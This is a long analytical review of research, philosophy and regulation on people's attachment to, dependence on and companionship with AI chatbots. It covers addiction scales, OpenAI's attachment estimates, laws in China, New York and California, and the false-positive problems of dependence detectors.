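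The researchers call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, after a finding about the early internet. In 1998, the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that new internet users became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When they went back to the same households, these effects had largely disappeared, which suggests that the first measured effect of a new technology may not be permanent. In a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less.

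The practice hypothesis has experimental support. In a study that Dunn described to the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them used AI to prepare for it, while the other half used AI for something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This finding applies only to people who have someone to talk to.

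The evidence that isolated people fare worse is mostly correlational. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Character.AI users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Zhang Qiyang and colleagues present a framework for existing evidence, not a new trial, and don't claim to establish causation.

A direct test would estimate how the effect of AI changes with the number of ties a person has at the start:

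change in contact = *a* + *b* × AI use + *c* × ties + *d* × (AI use × ties)

*b* is the effect of AI use on someone with no ties, and *d* is the change in that effect with each additional tie. The rich-get-richer argument predicts that *d* is positive, so AI does more good, or less harm, to people with more ties. Zhao and colleagues could estimate something close to *d*, because they recorded participants' social support before the break and assigned the break at random. But the differences between users that they examined were daily time and account age.

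The result might not favour well-connected people as simply as the argument suggests, because people can only lose contact they have. A manager who asks ChatGPT the questions she used to take to her colleagues might go from 30 conversations a week to 25. A widower who talks to a chatbot instead of making his weekly call to his one remaining friend would go from one to none. AI would have displaced five times as many of her conversations as of his, but her score on the Lubben scale might not change, while his could fall to zero.

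## The debate over companionship, reliance and dependence

Researchers can agree on how often a widower talks to a chatbot and how rarely he sees his friends, but still disagree about what the chatbot is to him. Some call the bond an attachment, like a child's to a parent, while others see heavy use as an addiction or deny that a machine can be anyone's companion. These disputes are partly about evidence and partly about what the words mean, so more data on use can settle only some of them.

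### Is the bond an attachment?

De Freitas argues that it is, because users of companion apps show all four markers of attachment. The evidence for some markers is much better than for others:

| Marker | Evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance | In interviews, 14 Replika users described daily conversations, and some kept the app open while they worked | Habit, since people also keep their email open all day |
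| Separation distress | Replika users mourned after the 2023 update and expected to mourn their companion more than any other product | Few, though people may predict their own grief badly |
| Safe haven | Short conversations relieve loneliness, and 12% of American teenagers in one survey had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support | Strangers can also relieve loneliness without being attachment figures |
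| Secure base | Students who had a wellness chatbot for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students without one | Any helpful programme might have had this effect |

De Freitas also reports two studies of closeness. Regular Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship they rated. The contrast suggests that how close people feel to a chatbot depends heavily on the product and on who chooses it, so findings about Replika apply to some chatbot users but not all.

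However, closeness differs from attachment. A mother may feel closer to her baby than to anyone else, but she doesn't turn to the baby for protection. De Freitas himself separates attachment from caregiving, the drive to look after someone who seems in need. A user who feels guilty about neglecting her chatbot may be acting more like its carer than like someone who draws security from it.

The main weakness in the case for attachment is the evidence for a secure base. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for this marker is the most tentative, because studies rarely compare a chatbot's benefits with those of other kinds of support. This gap matters under a strict definition of attachment. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, for example, requires both a safe haven and a secure base.

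The evidence for the four markers also comes from different groups of people. Suppose that 60% of an app's users seek closeness to their companion, 50% turn to it for comfort, 40% would grieve for it and 10% draw security from it. At most 10% of users could then show all four markers. If the markers were unrelated, the share would be

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

All four markers can therefore be present among an app's users without being present together in many of them, or in any.

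A defender of the attachment view could reply that people don't get all four functions from one person either. A chatbot might be someone's safe haven at 3 a.m. while her mother remains her secure base. This is fair, but it supports the weaker claim that chatbots can serve some of an attachment figure's functions.

Researchers could test directly whether an AI companion serves as a secure base, meaning that its support makes people more willing to face difficult things. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Mary Ainsworth observed that toddlers explored an unfamiliar room more freely when their mothers were there. An equivalent study could ask users to do something they had been avoiding, such as phoning an estranged brother. Beforehand, some would talk to their own companion and others to an equally capable but unfamiliar chatbot. If only their own companion made people more willing to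 call, it would be serving as a secure base. If both chatbots helped equally, the benefit would come from good advice.

Some users of companion apps seek comfort from a particular chatbot and grieve when it changes, so it is clearly more than a convenient tool to them. It remains unproven whether many of them have an attachment in the strict sense.

### Is heavy reliance a disorder?

Attachment researchers would call sadness when a chatbot goes offline separation distress, while addiction researchers would call it withdrawal. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. These answers might come from people who were addicted to Replika or from people who loved it. A widow who misses her husband isn't diagnosed with withdrawal,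 so distress at a loss can't by itself show that a bond is a disorder.

No official diagnosis exists for chatbot addiction. The two main diagnostic manuals do cover related behaviour, as the psychiatrist Vasiliu (2026) explains in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder.

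The two manuals set different criteria for gaming disorder. The core features in ICD-11 are impaired control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm. The American proposal requires at least five of nine criteria within 12 months. These include preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance (needing to play more and more), escapism, lying about how much one plays, loss of control, and damage to work or relationships.

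A questionnaire that simply counted the nine criteria could classify people very differently from one based on ICD-11. A teenager might think about her chatbot all day, miss it at school, talk to it for longer each month, use it to forget her worries and hide this from her parents. She would meet five of the nine criteria. But if she still sees her friends, does well at school and can stop when she wants to, she has none of the three core features in ICD-11.

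Many researchers start from six components of behavioural addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for these components on Reddit. They collected 794 posts and comments, mostly by searching for material about addiction, and kept the 334 in which people described a problem of their own. Of these, 197 mentioned at least one symptom.

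| Griffiths's component | Meaning | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | 55.3% |
| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | 32.0% |
| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | 22.8% |
| Withdrawal | Stopping causes bad feelings | 19.3% |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change their mood | 14.2% |
| Tolerance | The person needs more for the same effect | Not among the symptoms counted |

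Some of the accounts are hard to dismiss as ordinary enthusiasm. One person repeatedly deleted the app, could no longer enjoy old hobbies, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. Another dreamed about using a chatbot and woke believing they had broken a period of abstinence.

Shen and colleagues sorted the cases into three types. In "escapist roleplay" cases (125), people became absorbed in fictional worlds, and some had a history of excessive daydreaming. In "pseudosocial companion" cases (86), they became emotionally attached to a chatbot, often out of loneliness. In "epistemic rabbit hole" cases (13), they couldn't stop asking questions. The remaining cases had no clear type.

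If these types are real, the same remedy won't help everyone. Among people caught up in role-play, hobbies or substitutes such as writing stories reportedly helped in 18 of the 19 reports about them. Spending more time with other people helped in all four companion cases that mentioned it, but in none of the three role-play cases. These numbers are small, and people who recovered may be more likely to write about it. Still, the pattern makes sense, because spending time with other people doesn't replace the fictional world that a role-player misses.

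Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to the idea of chatbot addiction in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They note that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, and that researchers have produced at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction modelled on the criteria for substance use. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. They found no such evidence for chatbots, and warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

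Shen and colleagues present their findings as an answer to this kind of criticism, and the findings show that some people report all these problems. But they searched for posts about addiction, so they were bound to find people who believed they were addicted. Their study can't show how common the problems are, or whether a clinician would agree that these people were addicted. Only 63 of the 334 accounts mentioned conflict with other parts of life, the component closest to functional impairment.

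Vasiliu describes a clinical case that shows why doctors take the problem seriously and why it is hard to diagnose. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on a celebrity he admired. He talked to them for about two hours a day, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and to avoid romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days.

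The man was clearly in distress, but his depression may have caused his heavy use of the chatbot. Vasiliu notes that this can happen with internet use in general. He also improved without giving up the chatbot, which suggests that the romantic fantasy was a bigger problem than the technology. His two hours a day would not have distinguished him from the many people who use a chatbot for longer at work.

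Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, defend the addiction framework on the grounds that a behaviour can be addictive without an intoxicating substance. They are particularly worried about vulnerable people whose false beliefs grow stronger through intensive chatbot use, in rare cases to the point of psychotic symptoms. That harm is serious, but it isn't necessarily addiction, because a chatbot could reinforce someone's delusion in a few days, before a habit had formed.

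The objection by Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues is therefore stronger against claims about whole populations than against individual reports. Some people do lose control of their chatbot use and suffer as a result, but nobody has yet shown that they share a distinct disorder, or that heavy users in general are at an early stage of one.

### What dependence scales measure

Published estimates of dependence vary widely. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and another of students in Zimbabwe in which 33% showed addictive patterns. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. The studies differ in both the groups they surveyed and the questionnaires they used.

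*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. It found that they covered three different subjects: compulsive behaviour, excessive reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Eight didn't define what they were investigating. Many researchers had adapted older questionnaires on smartphones, computers or social media, and one study borrowed seven questions from a fast-food addiction scale.

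One scale that Dagnino and colleagues examined combined statements about all sorts of things. The table uses three of them, in shortened form, with invented answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | What agreement suggests | Translator | Lonely man | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I always prefer ChatGPT for finding information | Usefulness | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT is like a close friend | Emotional bond | 1 | 5 | 1 |
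| I find it hard to stop using ChatGPT | Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | 7 | 7 | 7 |

All three people get the same "dependence" score, but only the student reports difficulty stopping. A study that used the total score might find that dependence is correlated with loneliness, but it couldn't show whether loneliness was correlated with compulsive use or only with thinking of ChatGPT as a friend.

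Another scale, which five other studies in the review used, measures dependence partly through fear of becoming obsolete and worry about keeping up. An accountant who rarely uses AI but expects it to take her job could score highly on those questions.

Some newer scales distinguish practical from emotional dependence. The questionnaire in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* has separate scores for instrumental and relational dependency. A scale by Li and colleagues separates "functional" dependence, measured mostly as trust in what the model writes, from "existential" dependence, which covers withdrawal, tolerance and impairment. Dagnino and colleagues point out that these names can be confusing, because addiction researchers use "functional dependence" for dependence that *impairs* a person's functioning.

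The AI Attachment Scale divides the emotional side further. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, its developers, Kasturiratna and Hartanto, tested 15 questions on 1,259 people and distinguished emotional closeness, replacing human contact with AI, and moral consideration for the AI. A woman who loves her chatbot and has dinner with friends three times a week could score high on closeness and low on replacing human contact.

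The editorial also proposes distinguishing between the strength of a bond and a person's ability to adapt when it ends. Suppose two users have the same closeness scores before a companion app closes, and grieve equally when it does. A month later, one has started playing cards with a neighbour, while the other still can't work. The editorial calls the second user's difficulty "attachment dysregulation", which it presents as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome. If the hypothesis is right, no measurement taken while the service is running would be enough to identify the people at greatest risk.

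Dependence on AI is not always more severe than problematic use, although Vasiliu places it higher in a pyramid with addiction at the top. He defines problematic use by impairment or distress, and dependence as a felt need that may involve no clear impairment. A blind man who relies on AI to read his letters is dependent in that sense, but his use may cause him no impairment or distress.

### Can an AI be a companion?

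Philosophers disagree over whether a chatbot can be a friend, even to a user who is neither ill nor deceived. The classic objection draws on Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that friends wish each other well and know that they do. He thought it would be ridiculous for a man who loves wine to wish the wine well. At most, the man hopes it will keep so that he can drink it. If a chatbot has no wishes, a user's affection for it is also one-sided, even when it writes that it wants her to be happy.

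The philosopher John Danaher replied to this objection in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He argues that we can't look into our human friends' minds either, so we infer their goodwill from how they consistently behave. If a robot behaved like a friend just as consistently, we would have the same grounds to infer goodwill. Aristotle's ideal also calls for friends to be equals and to share much of their lives, but many human friendships fall short of that. Danaher adds that even if robots can't be friends in the fullest sense, they can be useful or pleasant ones, and may leave people's human friendships intact or even improve them.

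The two sides disagree about whether behaviour is the only evidence we have. We also know that other people have brains like ours and learned kindness much as we did, whereas a chatbot was trained by a company to produce warm replies. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, researchers could make the same model affectionate or curt by changing a single number. Danaher could answer that drugs and hormones also change how warmly people behave, without making their goodwill fake.

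Current AI companions have trouble meeting even Danaher's standard, though, because it requires consistent behavior. In February 2023, Replika's companions began responding coldly to users after the company changed a policy. A man whose friend dropped him overnight on an employer's orders would reasonably doubt that the friend had ever cared.

Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades, argues in *Alone Together* (2011) that sociable machines give people the feeling of companionship without the demands of friendship. In her view, chatbots only perform care, and people who get used to the performance may come to expect less from each other. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* cites similar work on relationships, which holds that AI may imitate some functions of a close relationship without reciprocity,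 mutual obligation or sacrifice.

Many users would accept the description and keep the chatbot. Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) were deeply attached to chatbots while denying that they were sentient or had rights, though they found this tension hard to live with. They had not been fooled, so an objection based on deception would not apply to them. Turkle's point about demands is a prediction about behaviour, and it would still apply, because a person can know what a chatbot is and still lose patience with friends who need something in return. The study of a two-week break from ChatGPT found a small effect on how much people saw each other, but it didn't measure what they expected of their friends.

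### One-sided relationships

In 1956, the researchers Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the word "parasocial" for the relationship viewers form with people on television. A presenter looks into the camera and speaks as if to a friend, and over the years a viewer comes to feel she knows him, though he doesn't know she exists.

Chatbots fit this idea only partly, because they answer. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) treats the bond as a special kind of parasocial attachment, one-way and non-reciprocal but with direct interaction. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a category distinct from parasocial ties and lists "reciprocal responsiveness" as one of its features. The two papers seem to contradict each other, but "reciprocal" can mean that each side responds or that each side cares:

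| | Responds to this person | Cares about this person |
|---|---|---|
| Television presenter | No | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | Disputed |
| Friend | Yes | Yes |

A chatbot with a memory can remember a user's operation and ask how it went, which a presenter can't do for a viewer. This may explain why people feel known by the chatbot. But the question isn't evidence of concern if the chatbot would ask anyone with the same entry in its memory. A nurse might also ask every patient the same question, but we have other reasons to think she cares about some of the answers.

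Banks's definition of companionship concerns a connection that the person enjoys and values for its own sake, so a chatbot could meet the definition whether or not it has feelings. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), which builds on her scale, describes companionship measured this way as a relational process, distinct from both a one-directional attachment and a pattern of use.

When Banks tested her questions on users, the answers formed two groups, which she named "eudaimonic exchange" (roughly, contact that people find meaningful) and "connective coordination" (roughly, acting in step with the machine). Her further analysis suggested that companionship may also come in two forms, one in which people value the connection for itself, as her definition requires, and another in which they value it partly as a means to something else. A shy man who enjoys his AI companion's company but mainly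 wants to practise conversation might fit the second form. Aristotle made a similar distinction between friendships based on character and those based on usefulness.

The definition also excludes unhappy bonds. A user who feels compelled to return to a chatbot that upsets her might be attached to or dependent on it, but it wouldn't be her companion in Banks's sense. Companionship, attachment and dependence can therefore each occur without the others.

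### The AI, the user or the interaction

Whether a usage log could help to settle these questions depends on where the relevant facts lie:

| View | What decides the question | What a log could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle and Turkle | Whether the AI really wishes the user well | Nothing decisive, since both sides agree on what it wrote |
| Danaher | Whether it behaves consistently like a friend | A lot, if the full text covers a long period |
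| Banks | How the user experiences a coordinated, lasting connection | Its duration and coordination, but not how it feels |
| Horton and Wohl | Whether the other side responds to this particular person | Whether the replies take account of what the user has said |

The Copilot study had conversation labels but no linked histories of individual users, so it couldn't establish companionship on any of these views. A complete record of one person's conversations would be better evidence, but researchers would still need to combine it with a questionnaire.

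In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) focus on the relationship between a user and a personalised chatbot rather than on the user alone. A chatbot with a memory adapts to its user, so by the 500th conversation she is talking to a chatbot that she has helped to shape and that differs from the one she used in the tenth. The company may also have updated the model without telling her. A useful log would therefore have to record what the chatbot remembered and which version was running, as well as what the user wrote.

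People can also use an AI less while their relationship with it continues. *Human-AI attachment* describes earlier research in which relationships with chatbots passed through exploratory, affective and stable stages. In the stable stage, people might talk to the chatbot less often, but the relationship could still matter a great deal to them. Similarly, a couple who phoned each other every night when they were dating may now only text twice a day.

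When chat logs conflict with what users report, researchers also have to decide which to believe. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) concludes that students underestimate their emotional engagement. It bases this on Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, in which a far larger share showed companionship in their chats than named it as their purpose. But those users were not specifically students, and they could name only one main purpose. Under Banks's definition, logs can't show that a user is wrong about whether the experience was positive or valuable in itself.

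### Tests of acceptable reliance

People can leave the nature of the bond unresolved and still ask whether someone's reliance on it is acceptable. The arguments so far suggest four tests:

- harm: whether the reliance makes the person's life worse, for instance by costing them sleep or work;
- exclusivity: whether the AI has become their only source of comfort or advice;
- loss of control: whether they go on using it after deciding to stop;
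- endorsement on reflection: whether they would approve of the reliance if they thought about it carefully.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the chatbot to behave, counts reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Its guidance on emotional support is more cautious. Claude can provide such support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it.

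The tests can produce different results for the same person, as two invented examples show. A retired teacher has talked to a companion app for an hour every evening since her husband died, and she discusses her grief with nobody else. She sleeps well, sees her daughter on Sundays and recently spent a week away without the app. She has thought about her use of it and is glad of it. A student has plenty of friends and good marks, and can easily go for days without a chatbot. But he has it write every apology and love letter to his girlfriend, and when he thinks about this, he wishes he wrote them himself.

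| Test | Retired teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Passes | Passes, so far as anyone can see |
| Exclusivity | Fails, as far as her grief is concerned | Passes |
| Loss of control | Passes | Passes |
| Endorsement on reflection | Passes | Fails |

The teacher fails the exclusivity test but passes the endorsement test because exclusivity is mainly a sign of future risk. If the app closes, she will lose the only listener she has for her grief, however happy she is with it now. That is a good reason to suggest a second outlet, such as a bereavement group, but not to take the app away. A company that looked only for harm would miss the student's problem, which is that he objects to the kind of partner he is becoming. Nguyen and colleagues separate overreliance from harm partly so that researchers can notice such cases.

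Relying on people's endorsement respects their own values, but their standards may adapt to what they have. If Turkle is right that people get used to less, a man who has forgotten what a good friendship is like may sincerely endorse a life without one. He may also think the question through with the chatbot, which may tend to agree with him. Conversely, a woman whose family laughs at a habit that does her good may disown it out of shame. And since people can want something without liking it, wanting to return to a chatbot doesn't count as endorsement.

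A fairer version of the test would ask people after they have lived without the chatbot for a while and are still away from it. The participants in the two-week break from AI were well placed to compare life with and without it, although the effort of abstaining may have affected their answers. If someone then chose to go back, knowing what had changed while she was away, her endorsement of her reliance would be more meaningful than that of someone who had never stopped.

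Logs can occasionally show that a person has failed this test. Sharma and colleagues described one group of Claude conversations in which about half of the users called their own pattern of use a problem but continued it. This is evidence that they didn't endorse their reliance and had trouble controlling it. The teacher and the student might never say whether they consider their use a problem, and the student's log would contain only a series of well-written letters.

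## How companies and laws act on signs of dependence

Companies and governments already act on signs of dependence, even though logs seldom show whether someone's reliance is harmful. OpenAI estimates how many ChatGPT users seem unusually attached to it and trains its models to answer them differently. Laws in China, California and New York require companies to respond to long conversations, a user's age or what the user writes.

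### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put the number of weekly users at over 900 million but gave no new estimate of attachment. If the share was still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

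To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a guide that separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Such attachment is closer to emotional overreliance than to fondness for a chatbot. But the signs come from conversations, so the estimate misses any neglect that users never mention. The announcement gives neither a full list of signs nor an error rate.

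The two percentages give a rough idea of how concentrated the signs are. If the attached users sent as many messages as the average user, about a fifth of their messages would show attachment (0.03 / 0.15). If they sent five times as many, only 4% would.

A weekly figure also doesn't establish how many people show attachment over a year. The yearly share could be 0.15% if the same people show it every week, or up to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if the people are different each time. OpenAI calls the figure an initial estimate and warns that later ones may not be comparable, so a fall to 0.10% might mean that fewer people were attached or that OpenAI had rewritten its guide.

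OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT responds. When a user says they prefer talking to AI over people, for example, the model should reply that it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it. The company estimates that its October 2025 update cut replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80% compared with the August version. In difficult test conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

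These tests score the chatbot's replies rather than the user's condition. A man might tell ChatGPT every night that it is his only friend, get an excellent reply each time, and still have no other friend a year later. The newer tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) simulate long conversations, but they also score only the replies, checking each one for violations. The report also describes stricter limits for users OpenAI believes are under 18. The model should not engage in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and ChatGPT encourages them to take breaks.

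Anthropic's researchers have rated Claude conversations for attachment and reliance, while Microsoft's Copilot studies sorted conversations only by topic and intent.

### What the laws require

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. The December 2025 draft would have required companies to monitor users' emotional states and levels of addiction, as The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* reported. The final version doesn't explicitly require that, but a company that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction must remind the user that AI generated the content, for instance with a pop-up.

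Separately, the company must remind the user to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary ties this reminder to users who seem dependent, but the reminder applies to all users in the full text, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates into Japanese.

New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), has applied since 5 November 2025. It requires companies to tell users of AI companions that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a reminder every three hours only for users the company knows are minors, and that reminder must also suggest a break.

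| Signal | Where | Required response | What the signal can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours of continuous use | China | Reminder about time | A long session, for any reason |
| Three hours of continuing use | New York | Notice that the companion is not human | The same |
| Three hours, by a known minor | California | Break reminder and notice that the chatbot is AI | A long session and the user's age |
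| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | China | Notice that AI generated the content | Depends on the signs the company chooses |
| Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | New York and California | Referral to crisis services | Possible danger, but little about the bond |
| Clear threat to life or health | China | Help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Probable danger, but little about the bond |
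| Age under 18 | China | No virtual partners or relatives | Age only |

Hours of use are a crude signal of dependence. The heaviest user in the trial by OpenAI and MIT averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so they would normally have received none of these timed reminders. A retired teacher who talks to a companion app for an hour each evening wouldn't receive any either, while someone who spends a Saturday on a fantasy adventure with a chatbot would get several. None of the studies of chatbot use found that anything changes at two or three hours.

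The New York legislator Alex Bores defends the notice by saying it interrupts the process of becoming emotionally attached, according to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. The users who mourned the companion app Soulmate already knew that their chatbots were not people, so if the notice helps, it may be because the interruption gives users a chance to stop, rather than because it tells them anything new.

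The content of a message can be much stronger evidence than patterns of use. If a user writes that he plans to kill himself, the company has good reason to respond, even if he first opened the app that day. From July 2027, companies must also report to California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That total counts referrals rather than people, and it would rise if companies got better at detecting crises.

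Only China makes dependence itself a trigger for intervention. 辛 (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the two American laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and attributes this difference to their aims. In this account, the American laws leave people to choose their own relationships with AI and step in at extremes such as suicide, while China also tries to protect relationships between people. The Chinese rules don't define the signs of excessive dependence, so a company could look for long hours of use, declarations of love or failed attempts to quit, each of which would identify different people.

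The laws also leave out many work tools. China's excludes work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that New York's excludes systems used primarily for efficiency or research. These exclusions are reasonable if the concern is romantic attachment, but a detector that looked for emotional talk would have missed most participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial, who became less lonely, on average, when they gave up AI.

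### Most people flagged would not be dependent

Suppose that 0.15% of a service's million users are dependent, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged user is dependent is

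0.0015 × 0.9 / (0.0015 × 0.9 + 0.9985 × 0.01) = 0.119,

or about 12%. The detector is right about 99% of users, yet wrong about 88% of those it flags. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Even if the detector found all 1,500 dependent users, the share of flagged users who are dependent would rise only to 13%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 57%. Nguyen and colleagues' transcript detectors would face the same difficulty on a real service.

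The problem may affect OpenAI's own estimate too. If its software simply flagged 0.15% of users, it can't have wrongly flagged 1% of all users. But a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that about two-thirds of the flagged users were flagged by mistake.

Repeated checks wrongly flag more people. If the detector ran every week and its errors were random, it would flag 41% of the non-dependent users at least once in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). A company could remove most random errors by waiting for a second flag before acting. Waiting would not help a novelist who drafts love scenes with a chatbot, because the same kind of text would set off the detector every week.

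If a flagged person has a 12% chance of being dependent, what a company can reasonably do depends on how much it would harm people flagged by mistake. In this example, it flags 7.4 people by mistake for every dependent person it finds (9,985 / 1,350). A measure therefore does more good than harm only if the benefit to each dependent person is more than 7.4 times the harm to each person flagged by mistake.

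A reminder that takes five seconds to dismiss would take up about 14 hours of the 9,985 people's time in total, so it would be worthwhile even if it helped only a few of the others. Suspending their accounts for a week would deprive them of a combined 9,985 weeks of access. Some would lose a tool they need for work, and others might lose a harmless comfort. The suspension could also hurt the people it was meant to help, since losing a chatbot can cause grief, and someone in a crisis may have been talking to nobody else.

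The wording of a message also affects how often it is wrong. "You seem to be dependent on this chatbot" would be false for 88% of the people flagged, while "You have been chatting for two hours" is true for everyone who sees it at the right time.

### Better detection needs more intimate data

A company could make fewer mistakes by learning more about each user, including the working hours and social contacts that would distinguish the night-shift nurse from the isolated man. But it would then hold files on its users' loneliness, health and relationships, and most of those users would not be dependent. A leak could expose this information, and the company might be tempted to use it to sell users things.

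OpenAI uses "safety summaries" to carry context forward because, it explains, signs of danger can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. For now, it uses them only to help prevent suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Signs of dependence are scattered in the same way, but the case for keeping such summaries is weaker when nobody's life is at stake.

Laws can also push companies to read users' conversations more closely. California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and the law firm ZwillGen infers that simple keyword filters won't be enough. Closer reading is probably more accurate, since "this homework is killing me" contains an alarming word but no sign of danger. But software has to interpret what people say about their lives to recognise the difference.

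China's rules include measures to limit the loss of privacy. Companies must protect personal information when they look for risks, let users delete their chat histories, and get separate consent before they train models on sensitive conversations. But the rules also require companies to identify minors and let parents see an overview of their children's use. A 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot because he is afraid of his father may have good reason not to want his father to see that overview.

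董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the Chinese rules sort vulnerable users by too simple a standard, and propose adding mental state and a risk assessment in advance. This could direct help to a depressed 40-year-old whom a rule based on age would miss. But people might then have to disclose their mental health before using a companion app, and those with most to hide might lie or go elsewhere.

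### When heavy use counts as success

Suppose a woman's use of a chatbot rises from 20 minutes a day to three hours. A safety researcher might see a possible sign of dependence and a product manager a satisfied customer, and they couldn't tell from the usage log which of them is right.

Companies often present growing use as a benefit. OpenAI opens its update on mental health by saying that its 900 million weekly users use ChatGPT "to improve their daily lives". OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also links wider use to economic value and AI's place in everyday life. These claims may be true of most users, but the number of weekly users is no better as proof of benefit than as proof of dependence, because dependent users also return each week.

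The results a company wants can also affect what it looks for. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its work with MIT. If a company earns more when people use its product more, it has a financial reason to set a high threshold for dependence. Outsiders who know only the final percentage of users counted as dependent can't easily tell whether it has done so.

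Lawmakers have tried to address this incentive directly. According to a California Assembly analysis, an early version of the state's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally, but the enacted law does not include this requirement. China's rules forbid companies to make dependence, or the replacement of social contact, a goal of their service. A company could still aim for longer conversations and deny that it wanted anyone to become dependent. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health, though the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

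Chinese companies must also submit safety assessments when they launch such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessments must cover how long people use the service, so officials could spot a sudden rise. If they did, they would face the same question as the product manager and the safety researcher.

### Cheap and reversible measures

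Companies don't need to wait for a perfect detector of dependence. Some cars suggest a break after two hours at the wheel, though they can't tell whether the driver is tired. Most drivers lose nothing by ignoring the suggestion, and a tired one may take it. A crude signal can justify a measure like this because it doesn't have to be right about any particular person.

Companies can also show people their own patterns and let them decide what these mean. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows users when they talk to Claude and what about, over a period of up to a year. Users can set quiet hours or break reminders, which they can dismiss, and the dashboard occasionally asks questions such as what they want to keep doing themselves. The nurse would know why she was awake at 1 a.m., so the company would not have to find out. The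 questions also give people a chance to consider whether, on reflection, they endorse their reliance.

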